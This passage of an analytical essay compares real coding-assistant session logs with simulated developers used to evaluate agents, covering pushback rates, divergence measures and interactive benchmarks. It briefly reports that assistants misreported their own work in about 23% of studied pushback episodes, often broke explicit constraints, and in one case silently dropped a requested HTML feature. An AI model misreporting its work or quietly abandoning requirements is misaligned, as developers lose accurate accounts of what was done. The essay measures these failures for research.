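The median editor session has three messages from the developer. The mean is 6.48 because a few sessions are very long, up to 156 messages. Of the 11,579 sessions, 6,715 (58%) have three messages or fewer.

Requests for new code make up 12.78% of messages in these short sessions, 4.71% in longer ones and 5.86% overall, which implies that short sessions contain only about 14% of all messages, or about 1.6 per session. Percentages calculated over all messages therefore mostly describe the longer 42% of sessions.

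Messages that redirect the assistant are much more common in longer sessions, where they make up 7.85% of messages, compared with 3.41% in short sessions. That is about one such message per longer session, but only one for every 18 short sessions. Most messages come from sessions in which users specify the task progressively, but the typical session has little progressive specification.

Developers often continue a task in a new session, so a requirement they discover at the end of one session may appear in the opening request of the next. Anyone who studies sessions separately would then count a late requirement as an early one. Linking consecutive sessions in the same project would reduce this problem, but the developer may have switched tasks between them.

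Tang and colleagues looked for common patterns in sessions with at least four messages. They represented each session as a sequence of labels and measured how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one sequence into another. They then grouped similar sequences and found six types of session.

| Session type | Share of longer sessions | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Focused iterative refinement | 23.81% | Requests to write or change code, 61% of messages |
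| Failure-driven debugging | 19.90% | Failure reports, 53% |
| Extended iterative co-development | 18.42% | A mixture, with a median of 27 messages |
| Planning and comprehension | 15.77% | Questions and requests for advice, 50% |
| Toolchain-oriented operations | 12.64% | Commands, documents and similar work, 55% |
| Continuation-driven delegation | 9.46% | "Continue" and other messages that control the pace, 44% |

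The types overlap heavily. They score 0.07 on a measure of separation where 1 means distinct groups and 0 means overlapping ones, so Tang and colleagues treat them as typical patterns rather than natural classes.

Late requirements seem most likely in refinement, debugging and co-development sessions, which together make up 26% of the collection (3,022 sessions). In continuation-driven sessions, developers usually give the task and its constraints at the start, then mostly tell the assistant to continue. This is close to specifying a program in advance, but only 4% of sessions follow this pattern.

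### Pushback is not a count of missing requirements

In the September 2026 version of *SWE-chat*, users push back on Claude Code in 45.7% of turns and interrupt it in another 4.5%. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the committed code it wrote.

An appendix to *SWE-chat* reports that agents ask questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wants code written, restructured or connected to something, and in 2.7% when the user wants code explained or tested. The paper doesn't reconcile these rates with the overall rate of 3%. These two groups cover about 44% of prompts, and the rest are about debugging, git or something outside the named categories. The rates could be compatible if agents asked questions in 1.4% to 2.7% of those remaining turns, which is plausible because a prompt such as "commit it" leaves little to ask about. This calculation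 is rough because it combines prompt counts for all agents with an overall question rate for Claude Code alone.

The 3% figure may also be too low. In the example of a question in *SWE-chat*, the agent uses a tool that pauses it and presents options to the user. If the count includes only questions asked through that tool, it misses those the agent asks at the end of an ordinary reply.

The pushback rate is hard to interpret because it counts both complaints about the agent's mistakes and new information from the user. The labelling instructions' examples of corrections include a complaint about a mistake ("you changed the wrong file"), a new fact ("actually the API uses POST not GET") and a change of plan ("actually, let's do X instead"). Interruptions have the same problem. One user asked an agent to update a README file and interrupted when it started running installation commands. The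 user then repeated the request word for word, which added nothing to the specification.

Pushback also leaves out some late requirements. Under the labelling instructions, "change the button color to blue" counts as a normal next step, even though the user may have thought of blue only after seeing the button. So the share of turns that add a requirement could be higher or lower than the pushback rate. In validation, the model labelled 67 of 100 messages correctly, so its separate counts of corrections, rejections and failure reports would also be rough.

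Tang and colleagues' study of pushback gives a more useful breakdown. Its sessions run up to April 2026 and include some from the first version of *SWE-chat*. The assistant had broken an explicit constraint in 38.33% of the pushback episodes, misreported its own work in 22.58%, and written faulty code in 17.82%. One assistant turned a small database change, meant to allow blank values in one column, into a full migration procedure. The developer's complaint was not a new requirement, because the developer had already given the relevant constraint.

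Misreadings of underspecified requests account for about 12% of the episodes, as calculated earlier. Broken constraints are more than three times as common, although one episode can have several labels. The study examined failures by the assistant, so it can't show how often developers change their goals or add something new when the assistant hasn't failed. The logs show a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes.

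Another result from *SWE-chat* suggests that some pushback comes from users discovering requirements during the session. Users pushed back in 74% of turns about the visual interface of a web page or app, and only one of the other 19 topics matched that rate. People often can't judge a layout until they see it. But an agent may also make more mistakes with layouts, so the high rate doesn't establish that users were discovering requirements.

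Some agents can prepare a plan before changing any code. Presenting it makes up only 0.1% of their actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Part of the difference is that a finished plan is a natural place to stop. Still, users evidently react to a description of the work as well as to finished code. In the customer example, if a plan had included "merge all records with a blank address", the user might have objected before Carla's record disappeared.

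### How browser chats continue

Conversations with browser chat show how later messages depend on earlier ones. In a December 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues drew a diagram of each of 378 multi-turn conversations from the merged LMSYS-WildChat set, which contains chats with older models. They found three structures:

- In a linear conversation (65.87%), each turn builds on the one before.
- In a star (15.61%), several independent turns all relate to the same starting point.
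- In a tree (18.52%), the conversation splits into branches, which can split again.

If people mostly respond to the assistant's latest answer, we would expect linear conversations. On the user's side, the simulation by Laban and colleagues is more like a star, because its shards don't depend on the assistant's last reply. Stars are the least common structure in the real conversations. Real conversations become more complicated as they get longer, and 61% of those with more than four turns are trees.

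The study also counted turns by purpose. Of the 1,219 in its table, 129 (11%) clarify a requirement, 58 (5%) ask for a new feature and 207 (17%) ask for a bug fix. The table omits confirmations and miscellaneous messages, so the shares of all turns are somewhat lower. Bug fixing accounts for 11.5% to 15.1% of the main tasks in conversations of two to four turns, and 25.5% in those with five. Conversations therefore seem to grow long partly because users need bugs fixed, not just because they keep thinking of new requirements.

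Many of the repairs were probably necessary because the model had not done what the user asked. The assistant failed to follow at least one instruction in 75.93% of conversations, as classified by a language model. Human reviewers checked a fifth of the data and agreed with more than 85% of these classifications. The rate was highest for trees, at 94%, but their length could explain this without any effect of branching. Trees averaged 5.7 turns, and the assistant failed to follow about 52% of individual instructions. If failures were independent, 98% of conversations of that length would contain at least one.

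In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues classified recurring breakdowns in conversations from the same set. Most often, the assistant left out something the user had already required (38.35%), followed by breaking code that had worked (28.63%) and repeating its previous answer (11.06%). Like the low rates for incomplete and ambiguous instructions discussed earlier, these are probably shares of turns with a problem, not all turns.

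One user asked for a program that would send an HTML email through a proxy, an intermediate server. The proxy connection failed, and when the user asked for a fix, the assistant rewrote the program to send plain text. If the user had then written "the email should be HTML", anyone who read only that message would have thought it was a late requirement. An annotator therefore has to compare every apparent new requirement with all the earlier messages.

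Real conversations also move between tasks. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify later user messages in 350 chats. Of these messages, 36.4% were new requests that the assistant could understand without the earlier conversation, 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier answer, and 33.1% referred back to the conversation without giving concrete feedback. The chats covered many subjects, including code, and all had five to ten rounds, so the shares don't describe programming alone or short conversations.

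Huang and colleagues criticise simulations that reveal one instruction in pieces for leaving out changes of subject and independent requests. In their example of a changed goal in programming, a user asked for code that grouped data with a method called UMAP, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model switched methods but kept a distance measure from the UMAP code, which caused a bug.

### Answers and reactions

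The simulated developer in SWEET-RL reveals requirements when the assistant asks. In real agent sessions, Claude Code asks a question in about 3 of every 100 turns, while users push back in about 46. If each turn with a question brought out one requirement, pushback would bring out as many if only 7% of pushback messages contained a new one.

The real share is probably higher. If 12% of pushback came from gaps the agent had filled wrongly, as in the episodes Tang and colleagues studied, reactions would reveal about 5 requirements per 100 turns. Ordinary follow-ups such as the blue button would add more. This estimate combines different sets of sessions, and one question can settle several requirements, so the margin is uncertain. But much of the specification in these logs seems to arrive after the developer has looked at the assistant's work.

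The other two simulators described earlier are closer to this pattern, because they also release requirements when the assistant sends code without asking a question. Because their specifications are fixed, they can reproduce when a programmer discovers a requirement, but not a change in the programmer's goal.

The logs contain few answers partly because the assistant asks few questions. If it had asked about blank addresses before Carla disappeared, the same requirement would probably have appeared in the log as an answer.

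## Compare simulated and logged developers as populations

Suppose a simulated developer asks where Carla's record went, in words a real developer might have typed. This shows that the simulator can produce a believable conversation, but not how often real developers have conversations like it. Each simulated conversation may look normal by itself even if the simulator leaves out a common behaviour or includes a rare one in half of its conversations. Finding these faults requires comparing many simulated conversations with many real ones.

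People are bad at spotting flaws in simulated users from individual conversations. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou and colleagues introduced ten kinds of flaws into simulated users, for example by telling them to approve broken work or to state all their requirements in the first two messages. Raters who compared a flawed conversation with an unaltered one scored 56%, barely better than guessing, with half credit for "unsure". When the flaw was stating requirements too early, they scored exactly 50%.

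Zhou and colleagues also counted how often users took actions such as refining the work, reporting bugs and telling the agent to proceed. By these counts, the spoiled users were further from real ones in all 200 random draws with 100 sessions per group, both for early requirements and for approval of broken work. With only 10 sessions per group, they were still further away in at least 80% of draws.

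### From conversations to frequencies

The most detailed comparison of this kind for coding comes from Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. Where Kim and colleagues compare each simulated reply with what the real user wrote at that point, Mehri and colleagues compare how often each kind of behaviour occurs. Their method, published in May 2026, has six steps:

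1. Take 5,000 English WildChat conversations in which the user wanted working code, each with a summary of the user's goal that GPT-4o wrote.
2. Give each goal to the simulator, and let it talk to an assistant until it decides that the goal is met or the conversation reaches a maximum length.
3. Have a language model describe the user's behaviour in every real and simulated conversation.
4. Turn each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together.
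5. Sort all the embeddings, real and simulated together, into 500 clusters.
6. Compare the share of real conversations in each cluster with the share of simulated ones.

The descriptions cover six facets of behaviour. Four concern the whole conversation: how users make requests, how they respond to the assistant, what context they give, and their communication style. The other two cover what each message does, such as answering a question or rejecting a proposal, using two existing schemes for labelling dialogue acts, DAMSL and SGD.

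The descriptions leave out what the conversation is about. For the developer who asked about Carla, a description might record a short, incomplete opening, a constraint added after seeing the output, and a complaint without pleasantries. It would not mention customers or Python. This developer could end up in the same cluster as someone who corrected a game's scoring in much the same way.

To check the clusters, Mehri and colleagues showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. The clusters evidently group similar descriptions, but the test doesn't measure whether the descriptions are accurate.

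### Missing behaviour and invented behaviour

Let P(c) be the share of real conversations in cluster c, and Q(c) the share of simulated ones. Mehri and colleagues report three measures of the difference, two of them versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

- forward KL: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) ln[P(c)/Q(c)]
- backward KL: KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(c) ln[Q(c)/P(c)]
- Jensen–Shannon: JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

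Forward KL is high when the simulator seldom does things that real users often do, and backward KL is high when it often does things they seldom do. The Jensen–Shannon divergence weights both mismatches equally. It is 0 when the shares are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, when no cluster contains both real and simulated users.

Here is an invented case with three clusters and natural logarithms.

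| Behaviour | Real share | Simulated share | Forward term | Backward term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States requirements when asked | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.243 | 0.365 |
| Objects after seeing the output | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.361 | −0.108 |
| Changes the goal | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.230 | −0.023 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.348 | 0.234 |

Forward KL is about 0.35 and backward KL about 0.23. The forward value is higher mainly because the simulator produces too little of some real behaviour. Real developers change the goal ten times as often as the simulator does, and this difference adds 0.230 to the forward total even though only a tenth of developers change the goal. If the real and simulated shares were swapped, the two totals would swap too, and the simulator's main fault would be producing rare behaviour too often. With the original shares, nine in ten simulated conversations are of the most common real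 kind, so a reader who sampled a few would probably find nothing wrong.

These values are not on the same scale as the published ones. If the simulator never changed the goal, the third forward term would divide by zero and the total would be infinite. Mehri and colleagues prevent this by adding a small amount to every cluster before calculating KL, which also lowers the result. The Jensen–Shannon divergence in the invented case is only 0.066, but it comes from three clusters and can't be compared with a value from 500.

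### How far the simulators are from real users

Mehri and colleagues tested 24 simulators: 22 general language models instructed to play a user, and two models trained as simulators. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.246. The trained simulator humanlm-opinion scored 0.247, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.248. A small Qwen model had the worst score, 0.608.

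Mehri and colleagues matched each real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. The divergence between these two groups of people was 0.028, while even the best simulator's divergence from real users was about nine times as large. The 0.028 is mostly chance, because two random samples of 5,000 from the same population, sorted into 500 clusters, would differ by about (499/8) × (2/5,000), or 0.025. The method therefore finds almost no difference between the two groups of real users.

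The size of that difference depends on the descriptions. When Mehri and colleagues clustered the raw conversations instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro's divergence fell to 0.059. They argue that the raw text looks similar mainly because both conversations are about the same task. This is plausible, since a request to remove duplicate records uses much the same words whoever makes it. The ranking of simulators is more stable than the absolute values, and hardly changed when they used anywhere from 50 to 2,000 clusters.

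Stronger models released since then won't necessarily simulate users better. Within the Llama family, the 8-billion-parameter model was closer to real users than the 70-billion-parameter model (0.423 against 0.469).

A simple classifier could also tell real from simulated users by their embeddings. Across coding and writing tasks, its accuracy ranged from 90.9% to 99.6%, depending on the simulator. On coding alone, its highest accuracy was 99.3%, and its accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 96.4%.

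The clusters alone can't explain that accuracy. With a divergence of 0.246, someone who knew only each conversation's cluster could correctly identify at most about 84% of conversations as real or simulated. The classifier must therefore be using consistent differences between real and simulated users in the same cluster. These differences needn't be important. For example, a simulator that thanked the assistant in every conversation would be easy to identify even if it revealed its requirements exactly as people do.

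Many simulators behave alike. In 30% of comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, less than half the smallest divergence between any simulator and real users. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier evaluations, where models trained to follow instructions kept using the same assistant-like language. So if an assistant does well with two simulators, the second result may add little evidence about how it would do with people.

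Mixing simulators can help if they have different faults. In the invented case, a second simulator with shares of 0.30, 0.51 and 0.19 would be wrong in the opposite direction, and using each simulator for half of the conversations would reproduce the real shares exactly. The errors of actual pairs cancel less completely. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation lowered the divergence from 0.246 to 0.226. Mixing the open model gemma-4-31B-it with Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 0.346, worse than gemma-4-31B-it alone (0.297).

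### Requests and context are closer than style

The overall score combines behaviours that simulators imitate well with ones they imitate badly. Mehri and colleagues also ran the method on each facet separately and got these results for coding.

| Facet | Matched real users | Closest simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.039 | 0.126 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Context | 0.029 | 0.202 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
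| Responses | 0.032 | 0.279 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Communication style | 0.028 | 0.356 (UserLM-8b) |
| Dialogue acts (DAMSL) | 0.026 | 0.370 (gemma-4-31B-it) |
| Dialogue acts (SGD) | 0.321 | 0.505 (UserLM-8b) |

The gaps are smallest on requests and context, the two facets that matter most for how people specify a task. The requests facet covers how complete each request is, what it leaves open, and how the user divides the goal between messages. The context facet covers what background the user gives, when they give it, and whether the assistant had to ask for it. A good model with a short instruction can evidently produce a mixture of complete and incomplete requests that is fairly close to the real one. The instruction did ask for some of this, since it described users as tending to be lazy and told simulators to split information across turns.

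The match is still far from perfect and varies by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's divergence on requests is about three times that of matched real users. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.260 on requests and 0.404 on context. It is about the size of the older Qwen3 model that plays the developer in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*.

Style and dialogue acts have much larger gaps. Ignoring style might be reasonable if the simulator only has to supply requirements. Dialogue acts are harder to ignore because the assistant needs to know whether the user accepts or rejects a piece of work. However, the SGD row is weak evidence because even matched real users differ by 0.321 there, so much of the simulators' score on that facet is unrelated to simulation.

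Mehri and colleagues then looked for the words that distinguish clusters dominated by real users from those dominated by simulated ones. They report the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding. The model reproduced some behaviour that one might expect a polite language model to avoid, such as rejecting proposals and pointing out errors, but not terse messages or blunt, authoritative commands. It also added a good deal of friendliness, including greetings, thanks and enthusiasm.

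In the customer records example, a real developer might type "keep the newest one", while the simulator writes "Awesome, thanks! Could you also keep the newest record?" Both messages convey the same requirement, but the second also suggests that the developer is happy with the rest of the program. An assistant that learned from such messages might take silence or bluntness from a real developer as a sign that something is wrong.

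The word lists also suggest less interesting causes of the gap. The missed terms include fragments such as "evaluation occurred" and "determine evolution". Mehri and colleagues filtered out very common words, so these fragments may come from phrases like "no evaluation occurred", which would describe a user who sent one message and left. Most CodeChat conversations end that way, but a simulator instructed to split its information across messages would rarely stop so soon.

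The invented terms include "direct termination" and "immediately termination". Simulators end a conversation by sending a special signal, and the describing model may have treated that signal as user behavior. Real users never send it, so counting it would widen the measured gap and make simulated and real users easier to classify.

### Differences that the simulators did not cause

The real and simulated users also talked to different assistants. The people in WildChat used ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024, whereas the simulators talked to Qwen3.5-122B, a 2026 model. A better assistant gives users less reason to complain and more reason to thank it. Comparing the simulators with the matched real users doesn't correct for this, because those users also had the older models.

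Another problem is that GPT-4o wrote each simulated user's goal after reading a finished conversation, so the simulator may start with a requirement that the real user discovered only in the fourth message. The goal can also leave out context. If the real developer pasted a function that crashed, the goal may mention the crash but not include the function. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that this lost context may account for some of the gap.

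UserLM-8b's training data came from WildChat and overlaps with the test conversations, so the model's lead on style may partly reflect training on messages from these same users. The result is therefore weak evidence that training on real messages helps a simulator sound like a person, though such training may well help.

None of the 24 simulators had a full hidden specification. Each had a short goal, with no reference solution or hidden tests to match, and determined when the assistant had met that goal. A simulator that has to release one requirement per turn, or answer every question from a complete specification, has less freedom to vary, so its conversations would probably fall into fewer clusters. The good result on requests therefore may not hold for the simulators that researchers use to train coding assistants.

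The real conversations also all come from browser chat. The closest evidence for agents is the study by Zhou and colleagues, who replayed 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps, games and design assets. One of their simulators, which used a model called Terra, included code in its messages 3.46 times as often as the real users did. In one session, a real user complained that a game overlay was "just like not updating", while the simulator playing that user named the faulty property in the code and told the agent which file to fix first. This is the opposite fault from that of simulators that are not allowed to write code, and it makes the agent's work easier in a way that most of these users would not.

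### People and simulators with the same instructions

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) avoids the problem of goals written afterwards. It compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 airline and retail customer service tasks. Both groups played a customer, received the same written goal and constraints, and talked to the same agent. The people therefore had a goal from the start, much as a hidden-specification simulator does.

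The people and GPT-4o still wrote differently. Three words or fewer were enough for 29.0% of the people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Polite words appeared in 15.3% of the people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273."

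Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. As with coding, the simulators were better at imitating how people give information than how they write. The best simulator score was 88.9 for information, where people scored 97.9, and 60.8 for style, where people scored 87.4.

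The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models that played customers made the agent look better than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated customers who cooperate too readily and volunteer too much information.

Asking for more realistic behaviour didn't solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt on one model, so a different prompt might work better.

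Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding. The results for humanlm-opinion support this warning, since it nearly tied for first place on coding but scored only 46.9 on their index. The participants were also role-playing, and people with a real refund at stake might write differently. Still, simulated users in both studies sent too few terse messages and were too polite, despite the different tasks and methods, so these are probably general tendencies of language models that play users.

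### Faults that frequencies hide

A simulator can reproduce the mix of behaviour seen in real users even when its individual users want the wrong things. When Zhou and colleagues gave simulated users a different goal from the real users, the counts of dialogue acts did not show the difference. This can happen because a developer who asks for the wrong program can still refine it, report bugs and approve it at normal rates.

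Two faults can also cancel out. Cutting sessions short made the simulated users look more realistic, because the unaltered simulator talked for longer than real users do. When half of the simulated users approved broken work, the study's population measures could not distinguish them from an unaltered group. The measures reliably told the groups apart only when all of the simulated users approved broken work.

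Averages can hide differences between groups as well. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks, and found that simulators were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A simulator tuned to match the average developer in a log could similarly be a poor match for beginners or for people writing in a second language. Comparing each group separately would show this, but it requires logs that record who the developers are, and WildChat does not record this.

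## Find out whether the differences change an assistant's results

If a simulated developer thanks the assistant more often than real programmers do, that only needs fixing if it changes the code the assistant writes. Counts of behaviour can't show whether it does, because they describe the user and leave out the code. Researchers have to change how the simulated developer behaves and check whether the assistant's results change too.

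### Separate the conversation from the developer's behaviour

The right experiment holds the task, the tests and the assistant fixed and changes only D, the rule by which the simulated developer reveals the specification. For the customer records, a cooperative simulator might list all five requirements as soon as the assistant asks. A terse one might approve the assistant's plan without comment and mention Carla only when a program drops her. Both have the same specification and the same tests grade the code, so a difference in pass rates must come from how they disclose the specification or from chance.

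Many comparisons start instead from the full written instruction and replace it with a conversation. This changes much more than the developer's behaviour, so it helps to split the drop in the assistant's score into two parts:

- conversation cost = score with the full instruction − score with a neutral simulator
- behaviour cost = score with the neutral simulator − score with a realistic one

Laban and colleagues measured an average fall of 39% in assistants' performance when the simulated user revealed a task over several turns instead of all at once. Finding out whether it matters how realistic the simulated developer is requires a different comparison, between conversations where the simulated developer behaves more like a real one and conversations where it behaves less like one.

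### A terse developer who inspects the code

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, June 2026) reports results that allow this split for five coding agents. It uses 25 tasks from each of three existing benchmarks (SWE-bench Pro, SWE Atlas and DeepSWE), chosen for their complex instructions and many requirements. The original benchmarks give the agent the complete instruction, but in *SWE-INTERACT* a simulated developer holds it, and the agent can learn about it only through messages. *SWE-INTERACT* still uses the original tests and grading criteria to check whether the final code is correct.

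The simulated developer imitates the expert nitpicker, the most common persona in *SWE-chat*. Its prompt describes a busy colleague who opens with a short, vague request and accepts any reasonable plan. If the agent asks about implementation details, the simulated developer usually answers "your call". It reveals most requirements only after the agent has committed some code. It then searches the project, reads the changes and raises one problem at a time, giving the exact name or format required. It can't run the code and has no information about how the tests work.

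The simulated developer therefore states most requirements in reaction to code, as programmers seem to do in the logs. But its specification is still complete and fixed, so it discovers nothing and never really changes the goal.

Opus 4.8 completed 50.7% of the tasks with the full instruction and 26.7% with the simulated developer. GPT 5.5 completed 48.0% and 24.7%. The scores with the simulated developer average two runs, one with Opus 4.7 playing the developer and one with GPT 5.5. Drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance. For Opus 4.8, the paper's 95% interval with the simulated developer is 20.2% to 34.3%, and the same formula gives about 40% to 62% with the full instruction.

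The other three models fell by 2.5 to 12.0 points, and for each of them the two intervals overlap. Conversation also raised Opus 4.8's cost per task from $5.09 to $11.80 and made GPT 5.5 take almost four times as many steps.

### Most of the drop occurs without the persona

Raghavendra and colleagues also ran a neutral simulator with the same task and tools, but with a generic prompt to provide requirements when the agent asked for them. This simulator used Opus 4.7, so the fair comparison is with the persona run that used the same model.

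| Agent's model | Full instruction | Neutral simulator (Opus 4.7) | Persona (Opus 4.7) | Persona (GPT 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% | 17.6% |

Opus 4.8's score drops 21.3 points in conversation with a cooperative simulated developer, and a further 6.7 points when the developer behaves less cooperatively. For GPT 5.5, the drops are 18.7 and 4.0 points. At least three quarters of each model's total drop therefore occurs even when the developer is cooperative.

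The persona lowered the scores of four models by 2.7 to 6.7 points and raised Kimi's by 1.3. With 75 tasks, each task counts for 1.3 points, so the largest difference is five tasks and Kimi's gain is one. Even if Opus 4.8 lost five tasks and gained none, which is the case most favourable to the persona having an effect, the evidence would be weak. If the persona had no effect and each changed task were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, all five would go the same way 1 time in 16, as with five coin tosses. The paper's intervals extend about 7 points either side of Opus 4.8's score, even with twice as many runs.

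Together, the five models completed 86 of 375 runs with the neutral simulator and 73 of 375 with the persona, a difference of 3.5 percentage points. A terse developer probably makes the tasks somewhat harder, but the true effect could be close to zero or much larger.

The persona's effect on the length of the work is much clearer. With the four models other than Kimi, the number of exchanges nearly doubled and the agents took 28% to 49% more steps. A developer who pays for the agent's time would notice this even if the final code were no worse.

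The agents' worse results in conversation are harder to explain than they look. In the one neutral conversation that the paper prints, the developer seems to give the whole specification in the opening message. If that is typical, the agents had nearly everything from the start and still did far worse than with the original instruction. The simulator may have lost details when it reworded the instruction, or the routine of planning, committing and asking for approval may have hindered the agents.

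Laban and colleagues could rule out the wording as a major cause in their study because their models kept 95.1% of their score when all the pieces came in one message. *SWE-INTERACT* has no equivalent run in which the simulated developer opens with the original instruction word for word.

### Some of the failures are the simulator's

GPT 5.5 labelled the causes of 287 failed runs. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14%. About 12% were for requirements that the tests checked but the simulated developer had never mentioned. The rest were for later changes that broke something that had worked.

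In one of the simulator's failures, the developer asked for a function that checks a web address against a list of allowed hosts. The tests also required the function to use a built-in list when called without one. The developer never mentioned this, so the agent's function crashed. Gul and colleagues described this risk.

The 12% is a share of labels, and one run can have several, so the fault's effect on scores is uncertain. As a rough upper estimate, if 12% of Opus 4.8's 110 failed runs had only this fault, fixing the simulator would raise the model's score from 26.7% to about 35%, recovering about 9 of the 24 points it lost. The simulator can't explain the forgotten requirements in this way, because the developer had stated them and the agent left them out of the final code.

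Some agents also worked out much of what the user wanted from a vague opening request. Raghavendra and colleagues had a language model score each agent's first plan against a list of the task's goals, and some agents' plans covered more than 80% of them. On a task about importing authors into a library catalogue, GPT 5.5 scored 96 out of 100 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 19, although both had the same short request and could search the same project.

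The scoring model probably scored plans too high, since almost every agent's score fell when it turned its plan into code. Still, the gap between the two agents suggests that the look-up test measures something real. The same request can leave much more undecided for an agent that reads little of the project than for one that reads it well.

By the end, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed over 90% of the goals on average but completed 19% to 27% of the tasks. All-or-nothing grading explains much of that gap.

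### Changing the model that plays the developer

When GPT 5.5 played the developer instead of Opus 4.7, with the same persona instructions, Opus 4.8 scored 8.0 points higher and Gemini 3.5 Flash 5.3 points higher, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.4 points lower. These differences are about as large as the persona's own effect, and just as uncertain. The top-scoring assistant also changed, from GPT 5.5 to Opus 4.8.

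GPT 5.5 reviewed the work more thoroughly than Opus 4.7. In sessions with Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 ran about 90 commands to inspect the work and spread its requirements over nearly 12 exchanges, while Opus 4.7 ran 19 commands and used 7 exchanges. Some agents did better with GPT 5.5 despite the slower disclosure, which Raghavendra and colleagues think is because they had received all the requirements by the end. Receiving every requirement may matter more than receiving them quickly.

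### Vague, mistaken and changeable developers

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) varies the developer's behaviour more systematically. Its agents fix bugs, and tests run after every turn. The simulated developer describes the symptom either clearly or vaguely, and offers a correct idea of the cause, a mistaken one or none. For example, a developer with a mistaken idea might blame a template for wrong dates when the actual cause is that the program converts the time zone twice. The most stubborn version of the developer gives up the idea only when the agent produces evidence from the code or a test.

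Wu and colleagues used sessions with a commercial coding assistant inside a company to estimate how often real developers behave in each way and how they switch between behaviors. Of the 13,530 sessions that changed code, 53% opened with a clear symptom and no suggested cause. Another 19% had a clear symptom and a correct cause, and 24% had a vague symptom. These labels cover only the symptom and suggested cause, not how complete the specification is. "Ann is still in there twice" is a clear symptom, but it leaves most of the customer specification open.

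Four agents worked on 50 tasks, both with a developer who was clear and correct at every turn and with one whose behaviour changed as it did in the logs. An agent scored 1 for a fix on the first of five turns, 0.2 less for each further turn, and 0 for failure.

| Agent's model | Always clear and correct | Changing behaviour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 | −0.020 |
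| GPT-6-Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 | −0.076 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 | −0.066 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 | +0.042 |

The largest difference, for GPT-6-Astra, is about 0.4 of a turn. The four agents rank in the same order in both columns, so a test with the idealised developer would have identified the same best agent. Wu and colleagues give no intervals for these differences, and one of the four is in the opposite direction. The clear developer also supplies a correct diagnosis, so the comparison mixes the effect of clearer wording with that of extra information.

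Ten of the 11 agents scored lower on tasks that opened vaguely. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.268 lower, with a standard error of 0.123, while DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash scored 0.088 higher. Only 17 of the 72 tasks opened vaguely, and they may be harder for other reasons. If vagueness does affect some agents more than others, a simulator that is too clear would favour the agents that vagueness hurts most.

The number of turns affected the ranking more visibly. Claude Fable 5.1 fixed the most bugs in one turn (31.9%, compared with 12.5% for GPT-6-Astra), but GPT-6-Astra had fixed the most by the eighth turn (81.9%, compared with 76.4% for Claude Fable 5.1). Some tasks can't be finished in one turn, because the developer reports a second bug only after the agent has fixed the first. The final differences are also small, and only 5 of the 55 pairs of agents had a statistically significant difference in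 final success.

*SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) tested all three *SWE-chat* personas in a small pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Each persona worked through the same 11 tasks, and the agent also attempted them from the original description.

| | Expert nitpicker | Mind changer | Vague requester | Original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks resolved | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Runs that broke a passing test | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

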